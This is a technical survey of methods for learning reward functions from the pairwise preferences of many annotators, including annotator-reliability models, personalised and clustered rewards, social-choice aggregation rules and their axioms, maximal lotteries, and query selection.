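Most statistical methods for handling unreliable annotators compare annotators with each other, rather than asking the same person a question twice. The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. A program first guesses the right answer to each question, for instance by majority vote. It then scores each annotator against those guesses, updates the guesses by giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeats these two steps until the scores and guesses stop changing. This works well when each question has a right answer and annotators err independently.

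When a minority consistently sees things differently, the same procedure gives it less influence than a simple vote would. Suppose ten teachers answer 100 questions. All ten agree on 70, and the same three oppose the other seven on the remaining 30. Scored against the majority, the three are right 70% of the time, and suppose the seven are right 99% of the time, allowing for an occasional slip. In the simplest version of the method, a teacher with accuracy a has a voting weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 4.6 for each member of the majority and 0.85 for each dissenter. One member of the majority therefore outweighs all three dissenters combined, and the program treats the majority's answer to every contested question as practically certain.

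Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply the idea to the ordinary users of a chatbot, who sometimes see two responses and click on the better one. A company can't choose what its users ask or make them answer twice, so it has few ways to catch careless clicking. Cai and Li propose to generate the two responses with two different models, one of them stronger. Attentive users should then favour the stronger model, while careless ones will pick each about half the time. In their formula, the probability that a user picks the stronger model's response is

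1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user would pick it and η, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. The program estimates how attentiveness varies across users, infers a value for each person from that person's clicks, and discards the answers of those who fall below a threshold.

The clicks do not determine η and μ separately. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with μ = 1 and an attentiveness of 0.2. This is another form of the 60/40 split problem. Cai and Li solve it by assuming that μ is the same for all users and that engineers or language experts can estimate it by labelling a few tens of examples.

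Because of that assumption, the method can mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. Suppose μ is 0.7 and some users reliably prefer the weaker model's plainer style, so they pick the stronger model only 30% of the time. The formula can't produce a rate below 50%, so the best-fitting attentiveness is 0 and the program discards their answers along with those of careless users. It also discards the answers of people who care about a different quality on which the two models are equal. Cai and Li suggest grouping users first or taking their prompts into account, which would help if people with unusual tastes also ask unusual questions.

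### What contested comparisons consist of

These methods misread real disagreement, so they do more harm when there is more of it. Zhang and colleagues sorted the apparent causes of contested comparisons in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets into ten categories. A comparison can be contested for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
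|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

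Length is the most common cause in both datasets. The columns differ most on refusals, possibly because MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The mix of causes therefore depends partly on which prompts the developers chose.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models learn where people disagree. They trained models on each dataset and measured how strongly each model favoured one response over the other on 500 held-out pairs. If a model had learned where people disagree, this gap would be smaller on contested pairs. They report similar gaps on contested and agreed pairs, although in one model, which predicted scores on a five-point scale, the average gap was 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on contested ones. A stricter test is to pick one contested pair and one agreed pair at random and check how often the contested pair has the smaller gap. Guessing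 would be right 50% of the time, while the ordinary reward models they trained scored between 44% and 49%, and two large publicly released ones scored 40% and 49%.

On MultiPref, training the model on every individual answer instead of the majority's choice made it less sure of everything, not just of pairs with a two-to-two split, which should pull its prediction towards 50%. Its average confidence on agreed pairs fell from 79% to 67%, and it got only 44% on the test. A version that predicts a spread of scores for each response did better, at 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was no less accurate about which response people prefer. It resembles the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues but does not assume that opinions of the two responses are unrelated. Another version, which learned how often annotators give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are improvements,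 but a developer who used such a model to set contested pairs aside would still sort many pairs wrongly.

Automated evaluation has the same weakness. Developers often have a language model judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge on MultiPref, and it picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed about. Where people disagreed about whether a system should comply or refuse, the judge rated the complying response better 68% of the time and the refusal better 18% of the time.

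A comparison can also make people appear to disagree, because it forces them to choose between two responses even when they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 participants in Malaysia three responses to each prompt and let them mark any number as acceptable. The 107 prompts covered topics such as religion, language policy and workplace disputes, and three participants judged each one. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other acceptable ones.

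The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options. Chua and colleagues also found no sign that participants who accepted more responses agreed less with the majority, although a sample of 20 could easily miss such a pattern. They present the study as showing that the problem can arise and make no claim about how common it is in Malaysia.

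### Sorting teachers into types

If teachers do want different things, developers can learn several rewards instead of one. Fitting each person's reward from their answers alone is seldom practical. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that learning one set of Bradley–Terry scores for m options takes at least on the order of m comparisons, and that on the order of m log m randomly chosen comparisons are enough. With 1,000 options, that means thousands of answers from every teacher. Methods for learning individual rewards therefore pool answers from similar people.

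Wu and colleagues assume that there are r types of teacher and that teachers of the same type have the same utilities. The program's data record which answers came from the same person, but not which type each person belongs to. The task would be impossible without this link between answers, because anonymous single answers do not reveal hidden types.

The hard part is recognising similar teachers from a handful of answers each. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible pairs, and two people who have each answered 50 of them will probably have no pair in common. For each teacher, Wu and colleagues count how often each option won minus how often it lost. They prove that reducing 4,950 mostly empty entries to these 100 numbers preserves nearly all of the distance between types of teacher while removing most of the noise. Two teachers can have similar numbers without having answered the same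 questions. The program then groups teachers with similar numbers and fits one Bradley–Terry model to each group.

When there are about as many options as teachers, the number of answers needed from each person grows roughly with the square of the number of types, times logarithmic factors. Even then, the guarantee allows up to a fraction 1/log n of each group to be misplaced, where n is the number of teachers, which is about 14% for 1,000 teachers. Wu and colleagues show that a few misplaced people have little effect on a group's scores, but those people still receive a reward learned for the wrong group.

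These results assume that the groups are equal in size and have unrelated tastes, and neither is likely in practice. A group with 3% of the teachers is harder to find than one with 30%, and two groups that differ on only one important question would have almost identical counts of wins and losses.

### Rewards built from shared components

People also don't fall neatly into types. Wu and colleagues describe an alternative in which every teacher has an individual set of scores, but the table of all teachers' scores has low rank. This means that a few underlying components account for all the columns. The utility of option x for teacher t is then

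U(t, x) = w₁(t)·f₁(x) + w₂(t)·f₂(x) + … + w_r(t)·f_r(x)

All teachers share the components f₁ to f_r, but each has their own weights w₁ to w_r. One component might track length and another technical depth, though the components may not have a clear meaning. Sorting teachers into types is the special case in which each teacher has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0.

The program learns the components and weights together. For each recorded answer, it computes the utility gap from the formula, converts this into a probability with the Bradley–Terry curve, and adjusts the components and that teacher's weights to make the answer more probable. Everyone's answers shape the components, so teachers who have answered few questions benefit from those who have answered many. Wu and colleagues cite a result that the total number of comparisons needed is about r · max(m, n) · log max(m, n). With three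 components, 1,000 teachers and 1,000 options, that is about 21 answers per teacher before constant factors, compared with about 7,000 for a teacher whose reward is learned separately. However, the result limits only the error over the whole table, and Wu and colleagues note that it gives little information about the error for any one person.

Once the components exist, the program needs few answers to add a new teacher. It holds the components fixed and estimates only r weights, so the number of answers it needs depends on r and hardly at all on the number of options. The choice of pairs also matters a good deal. If response A is both shorter and clearer than B, anyone who likes brevity and clarity will pick A, and the answer shows little about which they value more. A choice between a short, vague response and a long, clear one is much more informative.

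Learning a reward for each teacher this way still leaves the unit of utility undetermined, so anyone who later combines the personal rewards has to decide whether large weights mean that a teacher cares a lot or answers carefully. The components may also miss some tastes. If almost nobody in the original data cared whether a response worked well with a screen reader, there may be no component for it, and a blind teacher's answers will then look like an odd mixture of preferences about length and format.

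### Mixtures that do not track who answered

PrefMoE, the robot-learning system of Yuan and colleagues, also uses several reward functions, but it doesn't assign them to people. It contains four "experts", each of which scores a stretch of robot behaviour, σ, and a small network that decides how much each expert counts:

R(σ) = g₁(σ)·R₁(σ) + … + g₄(σ)·R₄(σ)

The weights g add up to 1 and depend only on the behaviour. Yuan and colleagues compared PrefMoE with PrefMMT, the same model with one expert, and varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, the two performed about equally. With 100, robots trained on PrefMoE's reward scored an average of 84.3 over six simulated running and hopping tasks, against 77.4 for PrefMMT. They conclude that a single model has to compromise between the criteria of a large and varied crowd, while several experts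 can each learn one of them.

The formula gives reason to doubt that explanation, because the final score R(σ) is one number for each piece of behaviour, the same for every annotator. If half the annotators prefer a fast gait and half a steady one, PrefMoE cannot satisfy both, and neither can any other pooled reward. It can, however, learn that people judge one kind of behaviour by speed and another by balance. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, which adds error without adding any difference in values. PrefMoE kept 88% of its original performance and PrefMMT only 74%, so part of PrefMoE's advantage with 100 annotators may come from coping better with mistakes.

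### How many repeats an average requires

Some purposes call for an average over teachers rather than each person's reward. One example is a leaderboard that should rank language models by their average utility to users. Earlier work had shown that one comparison per person can't guarantee this ranking, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao ask how many comparisons per person would be enough.

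In their set-up, a developer draws a person and a task at random, picks two models, and has the person compare them d times on that task. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and may differ in any way between people and tasks. Everyone has the same β, which the developer knows, and repeated answers are independent. The difficulty of the problem depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

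Estimating each person's utility gap from the share of wins, limiting the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averaging over people is the natural approach, but it is biased when people have strong preferences. If someone's true gap is 1, chance pushes some estimates above 1 and others below, and the limit lowers those above to 1 but leaves those below unchanged. The estimates for such people are therefore too low on average, by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√d. Averaging over more people does not help, because the errors all lie in the same direction. Aiyer and Shao prove that this method can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats for each person and task.

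Much smaller numbers are possible because a utility gap can be written as a sum:

gap = (1/β) · [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …]

where p is the person's probability of picking the first model and q = 1 − p. The term p³ is the probability that the first model wins three comparisons in a row, so three repeats are enough to estimate it without bias. With d repeats, a developer can estimate the first d terms and lose only the rest. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods does this by replacing the usual logarithm of wins over losses with a difference of harmonic numbers, (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses), divided by β. For someone with a true gap of 1 and β = 1, the average estimate is 0.46 after one comparison, 0.89 after four, 0.98 after eight and 0.996 after twelve. Because the error shrinks exponentially, the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ). A second method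 reaches the same rate by starting from the naive estimates and correcting each with a lookup table.

No method can improve on log(1/Δ). The probability of any record of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so we can learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to the d-th power from the answers. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that have the same values for all these averages but rank the two models in opposite orders. The two populations with a 76% repeat rate, which only a third question could tell apart, are a small example of this.

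Their last method lowers the average number of repeats by drawing the number at random for each person and task. It is usually one or two and occasionally more, and the method gives later terms extra weight because they are rarely reached. The maximum number of repeats still grows with log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant.

For a more realistic test, Aiyer and Shao grouped prompts from Chatbot Arena into 30 clusters and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes within each. They selected five language models and rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 in average utility. They simulated answers with β = 1, once with the clusters in their actual proportions and once with proportions chosen to make the naive method fail. The table gives the smallest number of repeats, from a coarse list of values, at which each method would rank all five models correctly given unlimited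 people and tasks.

| Population | Naive | Lookup table | Harmonic numbers | Randomised: maximum (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, actual mix of topics | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 (1.0) |
| Arena, hardest mix | 96 | 16 | 4 | 4 (1.8) |
| Artificial, Δ = 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 4 (1.8) |
| Artificial, Δ = 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 12 (2.2) |

With the actual mix of topics, one comparison was enough, so the argument for repeating comparisons depends on populations less favourable than this one. But averaging over everyone who asked about a topic removed any disagreement among them before the experiment began.

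The number of people and tasks also has to grow, roughly as 1/Δ² for the harmonic and randomised methods, so a difference of 0.005 requires about 40,000 times a constant. More reliable teachers also have to repeat their answers more often, because someone who picks the better model 99% of the time must answer many times before there are enough exceptions to estimate how strong the preference is. By Aiyer and Shao's error formula for these two methods, 12 repeats keep the error below 0.01 at β = 1, but β = 5 requires about 400.

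Nobody will give 400 independent answers to one question, and even four may not be independent if the person remembers the first. Leaderboards can partly avoid this problem by having the two models write new responses to the same prompt each time. The person then has no earlier answer to repeat, but the win rate also reflects how much the responses vary between attempts.

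## Choosing the rule that combines the teachers

Developers who learn a separate reward for each teacher, or each group of teachers, still need an aggregation rule to decide what a system that serves all the teachers should aim for. Sensible rules can choose different options for the same people. Suppose three groups of teachers, who make no mistakes, rate three options as follows.

| Share of teachers | A | B | C |
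|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 19% | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Each of the three options wins under at least one well-known rule.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it needs from teachers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Highest mean utility | Utilities on a common scale | C |
| Rescaled average utility | The same, after setting each teacher's worst option to 0 and best to 1 | Where each option lies between a teacher's worst and best | B |
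| Max-min | Highest utility for the worst-off group | Group membership and a common scale | B |
| Nash welfare | Highest product of utilities | Utilities with a meaningful zero | B |
| Borda count | Highest average win rate | Win rates for all pairs | B |
| Copeland | Most pairwise majority wins | The majority's choice on each pair | A |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first choices until one has a majority | Each teacher's ranking | A |
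| Maximal lottery | The mix of options that no other mix beats on average | Win rates for all pairs | A |

### Rules that use the size of utilities

Average utility lets a few people who care a lot outweigh many who care little. C beats B by 3.36 to 3.22 because the 19% rate it 10, but B would win if that group's numbers were 8% smaller. Comparisons can't show which numbers are right, and a developer who fits all the rewards with β = 1 will mistake a group's careful answers for stronger preferences.

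Rescaling gives everyone's ratings the same range. The 51% now rate B at 0.71, the 30% rate C at 0.8, and the 19% rate B at 0.1. The averages become 0.68 for B, 0.51 for A and 0.43 for C, so C drops from first place to last although nobody has changed their mind.

Rescaling assumes that the step from worst option to best matters equally to everyone, even though it is 3.5 points for the first group and 10 for the third. Using the original numbers assumes that a 10 from one person means as much as a 10 from another. Teachers compare options only for themselves and never weigh their own gain against someone else's loss, so collecting more comparisons can't settle which assumption to use. That choice is a value judgement about how much one person's gain should count against another's loss, and a developer makes it even by keeping the software's default settings.

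The max-min rule protects small groups. It picks B because B's lowest score from any group is 1, compared with 0.5 for C and 0 for A. Chakraborty and colleagues brought this egalitarian principle to reward learning in 2024 with a method called MaxMin-RLHF, according to *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

That protection also lets a tiny group decide the outcome. If 1% of teachers formed a fourth group that rated A at 2, B at 0.2 and C at 0.6, max-min would switch to C, however much everyone else lost. The rule also depends on all groups using a common scale. Even without this fourth group, C would win if the 19% had the same preferences but used numbers a quarter as large, because B's lowest rating would then be 0.25. Using smaller numbers can therefore increase a group's influence under max-min, whereas it reduces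 the group's influence under average utility. Estimation errors can also change the outcome, because a small group supplies few answers and the choice may depend on its poorly estimated reward.

Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, lies between the two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first has the higher product. Multiplying one group's utilities by a constant multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit. But it needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't supply. A loses in the example because 49% of teachers give it 0, which makes the whole product 0. If every rating were 100 higher, Nash welfare would choose C.

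All three rules belong to one family, the power means, in which each option scores

(w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + w₃u₃^p)^(1/p)

where w is a group's share of teachers and u its utility. Setting p = 1 gives average utility, p near 0 gives Nash welfare, and a very large negative p gives max-min. In the example the winner changes from C to B once p falls below about 0.91, so even a slight preference for equality is enough to reverse the result.

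Developers can't apply any of these rules to anonymous single answers, which reveal too little about how strongly teachers feel. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of teacher types in models with linear rewards. Response time may also reveal something about the strength of a preference. Such data help to compare the strengths of one person's preferences, but putting two people on the same scale still requires an assumption in the model.

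### Rules that use only rankings

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by ignoring how strongly people feel. Pooling the teachers' answers implicitly applies one such rule, the Borda count, which gives B an average win rate of 65%, A 51% and C 34%. B wins and, like the winner in the earlier example, is nobody's last choice.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the developers add a slightly worse copy of A, which every teacher ranks just below A. A now wins 67% of its comparisons on average and B only 60%, so adding an option that nobody ranks first puts A in first place. This can easily happen with language models, because their sampled responses often include several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any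 other sampled response. This requires defining how close two responses are. If A and its copy share A's original weight, B returns to first place.

The Copeland rule picks A, which beats both rivals by 51% to 49%. Developers often use this rule unintentionally because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, replacing individual answers with the majority's choice before fitting a reward produces the Copeland ranking. The rule favors the majority's choice but treats a 51% win like a unanimous one. Here it leaves 49% of teachers with an option they rate at 0.

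Applying the rule correctly also means counting teachers rather than answers, because teachers make more errors when their preferences are weak. If each teacher answered once with β = 1, A would win only 43% of its comparisons with B, so a majority vote over those answers would favour B even though most teachers prefer A. Recovering that majority would require several answers from each teacher or a separate reward fitted to each one.

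Instant runoff picks A immediately because A has 51% of first choices. Its usual weakness is that it can eliminate a good compromise early. If the same three groups made up 45%, 25% and 30% of teachers, B would have the fewest first choices and drop out. C would then beat A by 55% to 45%, although majorities prefer B to A and to C. The rule is attractive for language models mainly because adding a near-duplicate answer doesn't change which substantive answer wins.

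### What the axioms establish

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares rules by the properties, called axioms, that they guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if every teacher prefers one response to another, the learned reward ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency applies when some ranking agrees with the majority of teachers on every pair of responses. If a reward of the permitted form can produce that ranking, the learned reward must produce it. The results apply to teachers who want different things and report complete rankings without errors.

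Bradley–Terry fitting fails the majority axiom in the three-option example, where the majority ranking is A, B, C but the fitted reward puts B first. The fit still satisfies unanimity when each option's reward can vary freely. Ge and colleagues prove that it can violate unanimity when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a response's features.

In their example, each response has two features, say length and clarity. Three responses score (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group values both features equally and ranks the responses in that order, while the smaller group cares only about brevity and ranks them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three rewards equally, which is possible with these features only if the reward favours length and ignores clarity.

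Suppose each response now has a near-copy. The copy of the third response is a little shorter than the original, but it gains more in clarity than it loses in length. Both groups prefer the copy, but the fitted reward ranks it below the original because it is shorter. The two versions are so similar that their comparison has little influence on the fit, which mainly reflects the pairs that are further apart.

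*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, when their parameters are suitably bounded. For linear rewards, the paper shows that unanimity does hold in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the paired responses are always equally far apart, but the majority axiom can fail even in that case.

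How much this matters depends on who is voting. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that hundreds of people will rarely agree on anything. They find unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because a response could be better on every principle and still receive a lower reward. The two responses in the example above are nearly identical, so getting their order wrong would do little harm by itself. But the example shows that the reward can put two responses in the wrong order even when every voter in the data agrees on the right one.

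Taking majority votes first does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority results must sometimes violate unanimity. They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its steps. The rule scores each response by its Copeland record and fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the highest-scoring remaining response that still lets some set of feature weights produce the ranking so far. It never places a response above one that every teacher prefers to it.

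The resulting reward satisfies both axioms and two others. A response that most teachers rank first always wins, and moving a winner up some teachers' rankings can't make it lose. The number of linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of responses, so 1,000 responses could require on the order of a million. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another method based on linear programming. The method removes enough majority results to eliminate contradictions among them, and the paper proves that it never removes a unanimous result.

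These guarantees apply to the responses that teachers have ranked, but a deployed system will mostly produce new ones. They also favor majorities. In the three-option example, any method that satisfies the majority axiom ranks A first whenever its reward can represent the majority ranking, regardless of how this affects the other 49%.

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four attractive conditions at once. The rule would have to work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, rank any two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoid simply copying one person. The Borda count breaks the third condition, since removing C from the list would put A ahead of B.

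The theorem doesn't imply that every rule is equally bad or that a good collective objective is impossible for a particular population, and it doesn't show how often a rule will go wrong. Park and colleagues note that theorists responded by replacing rankings with numbers, as average utility does. If the numbers stay fixed, the ranking of A and B by average utility doesn't depend on C. Rescaling makes the ranking depend on C again, because without C the rescaled averages are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and A wins. Using numbers therefore avoids Arrow's result only if developers are willing to compare utilities between people.

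### Majority cycles and lotteries

Majorities can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any single reward must then contradict at least one majority.

Cycles are more likely when rankings are widely scattered and there are many options. If every possible ranking is equally common, a large random sample of teachers has about a 9% chance of producing a cycle with three options. With ten options, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 49%. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along one dimension, such as length, and each teacher likes a response less the further it is from their favourite length. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu, Long and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of teachers grows. That can't hold for every population,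 because drawing more teachers from the three-option example would make its majority ranking more certain.

Dong and colleagues study how cycles affect a reward model that represents responses with a limited set of features. Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next two-thirds of the time. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the model must predict a 50% split between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model still can't fit the answers, because they form a cycle.

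The reward's excess prediction error is the sum of the error from distinctions the features miss and the error from conflicts that no single reward can fit. More detailed features reduce the first error but can increase the second by exposing more conflicts. In tests with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

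Coarse features hide some of the disagreement without resolving it. The second part of the error measures majority cycles only indirectly, because it also includes other departures from a single Bradley–Terry model. These other departures can arise when teachers share one goal but differ in reliability.

A maximal lottery handles cycles by giving each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. Each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, which gives 57% for A, 14% for B and 29% for C. No other mix of options beats this one on average. When one option beats all its rivals, the lottery always picks it, so in the three-option example it does not protect the 49% who rate A at 0.

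Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy no rival can beat, targets this lottery. They tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour from 2,048 simulated comparisons. Three of five people ranked blue first, then red, then green. The other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. Standard RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time, while the lottery method made it answer "blue". When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to "blue" as well. When majority preferences formed a three-way cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF produced one arbitrary colour.

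The experiment confirms the theory, but only with one prompt, three possible answers and no human teachers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can, however close they are. Random answers may be acceptable for a question about a favourite colour, but much less so for medical advice, where two people with the same question could receive opposite answers.

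### Combining rewards or voting on outputs

Developers can apply the combining rule before or after training. In one of their methods, Park and colleagues apply it before training. They estimate each person's reward, combine the estimates using a rule from a family that satisfies six axioms, and train one policy on the result. They also consider asking people to assign probabilities to several answers, which reveals more about strength of preference than a single choice does.

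When the rule is used to shape a policy, the best policy may be a mixture of responses. If the system must always give the same response, the max-min choice is B, but the 19% then receive a utility of only 1. A system that gives A 39% of the time, B 36% and C 24% gives every group an average utility of 2.79. That is a clear improvement if people use the system often, but it helps little when a decision is made only once, because the draw could still leave a group with 0.

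Combining the rewards before training means the system needs little extra computation when it answers. But changing the rule requires more training, and the trained policy may not have the reward's good properties. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn a small difference between two rewards into a large difference in the system's output.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes combining people's preferences by vote after learning a reward for each person. The pipeline first learns a few shared reward components and a set of weights for each person. When a question arrives, a language model writes several candidate responses, each member of a "jury" of personal rewards ranks them, and a voting rule picks the response that the user sees. Doubling all of a juror's weights leaves that juror's ranking unchanged, so the vote doesn't compare utilities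 between people. Developers can inspect how each juror voted, and they can change the voting rule without retraining the language model.

Developers can update the jury as values change by asking new people a small set of questions, estimating their weights on the existing components and removing the oldest jurors. Freedman proves that if values shift by at most δ per period and the jury covers the last ω periods, old opinions add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error in representing the current population. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population. The components stay fixed, so the pipeline could miss new kinds of concern.

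Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She described their values by six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) and set the typical weights for each century by hand. Each century had two camps, such as traditionalists and reformists in the 16th. Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, which were rated on the six concerns. Freedman then estimated personal rewards from simulated comparisons, and these rewards ordered pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century.

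Juries of 30 then chose among ten responses to each of three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and compared the most frequent winners under four rules: Borda, Copeland, instant runoff and plurality, which counts only first choices. The most frequent winner was the same under all four rules in seven of the nine cases where the jurors came from one century, but in only one of the three cases where the jury mixed all three centuries.

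When mixed juries voted on gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the response that 16th-century juries preferred, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century favourite. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another far more than the other jurors did, which probably helped them under rules that start from first choices. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of the mixed juries.

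These results show that the rule can matter more when a jury is divided, but twelve cases can't establish how often it does. Comparing the most frequent winners also doesn't show how often two rules disagreed about the same jury. Freedman chose topics on which she expected the centuries to differ, and she notes that the simulated values are based on moral dimensions that researchers have validated across populations but not across time. She also suggests that a varied jury would be harder for an AI system to exploit than a single reward, but the experiment didn't test this. A jury can choose only among the responses it receives, so whoever generates them still has a good deal of influence.

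### One objective or many

Personalised systems avoid much of this conflict. If each group in the three-option example received its favourite, average utility would be 5.44, compared with 3.36 for the best single option. There seems to be little reason for a majority's taste in length, tone or level of detail to bind anyone else. Personal rewards can also preserve variety, whereas training on a single reward can make a system repeat a narrow range of majority-approved responses, as Halpern and colleagues describe.

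The statistical case is less one-sided. Park and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a pooled reward is biased for people with unusual preferences, while a personal one is less certain because it is based on fewer answers. Shared components reduce this problem but don't remove it. Separately, Halpern and colleagues warn that a system fitted closely to its user may narrow what the user reads and reinforce their existing views.

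Personalisation also doesn't help when one decision affects everybody. Freedman's examples of where AI already plays a part include moderating online communities and allocating organs for transplant. If a forum's members disagree about a post, the forum can't both delete it and keep it. Personalisation doesn't help either when an answer that pleases its reader could harm someone else, because the reader's reward leaves out the other person's utility.

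Many systems face both kinds of question, so developers could use a collective rule to set limits that protect other people, and personal rewards within those limits. Fewer decisions would then depend on the choice of rule, though people may also disagree about where the limits should lie. Halpern and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, in which a system learns several rewards for different parts of the population. Such a system can show a user several answers, follow the reward that best matches the user's stated preferences, or look for a statement that different groups can accept.

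## Choosing which comparisons to ask

The result of any rule for combining answers depends on which comparisons the developers asked teachers to make. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, so developers can ask about only a small sample, and each answer supplies at most one bit of information. In query selection, the learning program chooses that sample. It fits a reward to the answers so far, scores a pool of candidate pairs by how useful an answer would be, sends the highest-scoring pairs to teachers, and refits the reward. Most scoring rules assume that all teachers share one reward function and that their answers differ from it only by mistake.

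### Four ways to score a comparison

Suppose four reward functions fit the existing answers equally well. Each predicts how likely a teacher is to prefer the first response in a pair. The table shows how three rules score four candidate pairs.

| Pair | The four predictions | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 51%, 51%, 51%, 51% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
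| Slight conflict | 55%, 55%, 45%, 45% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Sharp conflict | 90%, 90%, 20%, 20% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Same winner, different margins | 95%, 95%, 55%, 55% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |

Volume removal looks for questions whose answers will rule out many candidate reward functions. Each answer reduces the weight of the functions that considered it unlikely, and the rule maximises the reduction that even the less helpful answer would bring. If m is the average of the predictions, the score is

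min(m, 1 − m)

The volume removal score depends only on how close the average is to 50%. Near-duplicates therefore score higher than the sharp conflict, although an answer about them would teach the learner nothing. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* that volume removal picks noisy, uninformative questions for this reason. In some of their simulations, it did worse than choosing questions at random.

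Under the disagreement rule, each reward function votes for the response to which it gives the higher reward. If a share v votes for the first response, the pair's score is the variance of the votes, v(1 − v). Developers often use this rule with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same answers. The rule gives near-duplicates a score of 0 but can't distinguish a slight conflict from a sharp one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends a similar measure for ordinary classification, where only the predicted label matters. A reward function also has to get the margins right, and the fourth pair in the table shows that the votes don't reflect them.

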